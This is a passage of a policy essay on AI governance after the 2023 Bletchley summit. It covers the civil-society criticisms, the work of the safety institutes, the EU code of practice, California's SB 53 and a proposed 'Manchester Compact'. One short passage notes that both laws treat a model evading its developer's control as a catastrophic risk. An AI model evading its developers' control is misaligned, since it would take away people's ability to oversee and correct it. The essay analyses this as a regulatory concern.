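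The letter objected that the summit had sidelined the people whose lives and jobs AI affects most. It also objected to the agenda, which it considered too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Its examples of present harms included:

- an algorithm that fires somebody from their job
- a lender that unfairly profiles people by identity or postcode
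- biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing
- a few large companies that squeeze out artists and small businesses

Kate Bell of the TUC complained that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table". The UK government named 46 organisations from academia and civil society as confirmed attendees, and none was a trade union.

The same list gives less support to the letter's description of the summit as dominated by big technology companies. It includes about 40 companies and other industry participants, slightly fewer than the 46 academic and civil society organisations. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which both signed the letter, had places at the summit, as did the Algorithmic Justice League, which is known for its work on bias. However, many of the 46 were universities and research institutes, which can study how AI affects workers but cannot speak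 for them.

The organisers argued that a useful discussion had to be small and focused. The UK government said it did not want to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them. It held a round table with civil society groups, supported four official pre-summit events with partners such as the Royal Society, and took questions from the public online. Computer Weekly reported that Sunak told people not to lose sleep over existential risks for now, but thought the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if those risks materialised.

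This is a reasonable case for a two-day meeting. International bodies had worked on discrimination for years, but governments had barely begun to discuss how to handle a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A meeting on every harm from AI might have achieved very little. The summit also discussed present harms. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises a round table on AI in society, whose participants described known risks from frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy" and human rights.

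The narrow focus is harder to defend in the lists that companies later signed. The White House list of July 2023 included bias and discrimination, but the Seoul text of May 2024 did not mention either. Workers still had no part in the discussions, and the harms that worried them had become less prominent.

Better representation would have solved only part of the problem, because the lists addressed developers. Suppose an employer buys a program to score its staff and fires the bottom 5%. The developer can test the program for bias, but the employer decides whether a dismissed worker gets an explanation and a chance to appeal. A union would probably have asked for both, but a list of practices for developers such as OpenAI or Google could not have provided them.

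In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of governance. Some critics accused AI companies of using the term to keep their current products unregulated.

### What governments asked of themselves

All three documents are almost entirely about what companies should do, although governments use AI too and could have added duties for public bodies. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said in response to the summit that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

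The lists also barely cover what officials should do with the information companies send them. If a company told its home government that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, no official had to investigate, warn other countries or even reply.

At Bletchley, Michelle Donelan's round table concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and no substitute for government standards and regulation. Other participants wanted governments to clarify how existing laws on privacy and liability applied to AI, set an example through their own purchasing, and put ordinary citizens on advisory boards. But the UK published these points as a record of the discussion, not as policy, so no government had to act on them.

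Testing was the main job governments did take on. The UK and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. Donelan's round table wanted the institutes to provide standardised tests that did not come from the companies. Another round table noted that governments still had to work out what the institutes would do.

An institute of this kind partly addresses the complaint that companies judge their own work. Its staff do not depend on a product's sales, and they can use secret weapons information that a company may not have. The British institute has since tested many models and found serious flaws in their safeguards.

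But the institute works by agreement with companies. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, and Google appears to have given it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public. It also examines models more than it examines companies. It could find that a model's filters are weak without learning whether the company protects the model's weights, answers reports of flaws or keeps the other promises on the lists.

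Institutes can also change with the government. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, a few months after the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name. Testing continued after both changes, but a minister can take away the purpose of an institute that exists by ministerial decision.

### From lists to law

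Supporters of the lists could accept all these criticisms and reply that the lists were a temporary measure, which didn't need inspectors or fines because a law would soon provide them. The White House called its commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In September 2023 the White House said it was moving urgently on regulatory action.

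President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made one of the promises mandatory at the federal level, requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Congress had not passed a law to replace it, and by September 2026 the White House was again asking companies for voluntary promises.

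The closest successors to the lists came from the EU and California. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a company can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

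California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is fully binding. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The table compares both texts, as first adopted, with the eight White House commitments and the two main additions from Seoul.

| Listed item | EU code | California's SB 53 |
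|---|---|---|
| Testing by the company | Required | Company must publish its approach and follow it |
| Testing by outsiders | Required, with exceptions | Company must disclose how far it used outsiders |
| Sharing information | Serious incidents, to EU and national authorities | Critical safety incidents, to the state |
| Security of model weights | Required | Company must publish its approach and follow it |
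| Rewards for reporting flaws | Suggested as one option | Not required, but the company must offer a way to contact it |
| Marking AI-generated content | Not in the code, but in the AI Act | Not included, but another state law covers it |
| Public reports | Full report to the EU, public summary where necessary | Required |
| Research on societal risks | Not included | Not included |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | Not included | Not included |
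| Thresholds for severe risk | Required, but the company chooses them | Required, but the company chooses them |
| Stopping if risks are too high | Required, by the company's own criteria | Only if the company's framework requires it |

In the EU column, "required" means a company accepts the duty by signing the code. The Act requires testing and security from every developer in its scope, but it is less detailed than the code on outside testers and thresholds.

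Most of the items that outsiders could check became duties in at least one of the two places. SB 53 also partly addresses the missing email addresses by requiring developers to give people a way to contact them. Neither text includes research on societal risks or work on great challenges such as curing cancer. These were the two items that companies could hardly fail to fulfil, so they would be difficult to enforce with fines.

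Both texts also cover loss of control, which the lists had mostly left to research. The EU code names it as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. Even if a legislature makes companies look for this problem and explain how they would respond, it cannot supply a method for aligning a model.

Companies in both places still choose their own thresholds, which was the largest weakness of the Seoul text. A company that considers $100 billion of extra damage a year tolerable could write that into its framework, and SB 53 would then require it to keep to that limit. The company could also raise the limit later if it published the change and its reasons. The law is still a considerable improvement on a promise, because it penalizes a company for breaking its own rules while they are in force.

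The penalties vary a lot. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the example of Acorn and Bramble, breaking a promise was worth $4 billion, so a company that thought only about money would pay the fine and release early. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, still less than the $4 billion gain. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more than the fine.

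The lists only partly explain these laws. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. The lists' influence is clearer in California, where the law requires the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. Legislators may find it easier to require something that several companies already do, since the companies cannot then claim it is impossible.

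The new laws also make it unclear whether the old promises still apply. The White House text doesn't specify whose regulations would end them, or who decides whether the issues are substantially the same. A company could argue that the EU and California had now covered most of the list and that it was free of the rest, including the bounties that neither law requires. Critics could reply that a Californian law about catastrophic risks can't replace a national promise that also covers bias.

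These laws offer fairly little to the people who wrote to Sunak. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 would help someone fired by an algorithm. The AI Act has separate rules for AI in hiring, lending and policing, with duties for employers and public bodies as well as developers. Those rules are closer to what the letter's signatories wanted.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain, which started the summits, still had no dedicated AI law at the end of 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a new international agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he was worried that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four "guardrails":

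- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Independent checking is now one of the main items, unlike in 2023. Alignment comes first, although the government avoids the word. But the AI Security Institute warned the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments might agree on a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build. The institute is due to publish details of possible international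 standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The announcement includes money for testing and an offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries and help companies with independent evaluations. The only fines it mentions are in a separate bill on cyber security. It attaches no penalty to the four guardrails and does not explain what governments would do if a company refused or failed an evaluation.

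Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for such a law, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in September. In its reply, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

A decent argument for this order is that countries can face the same choice as Acorn and Bramble, since a government that imposes strict rules alone may lose companies to other countries. An agreement among the G20 would make that less likely, provided each country could tell whether the others were keeping to it. But the G20 includes rivals such as the United States and China, and Britain would be waiting for all of them, whereas the EU and California did not wait for such an agreement.

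Burnham hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, four years after Bletchley. He acknowledged that AI may advance too quickly for that timetable and that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then.
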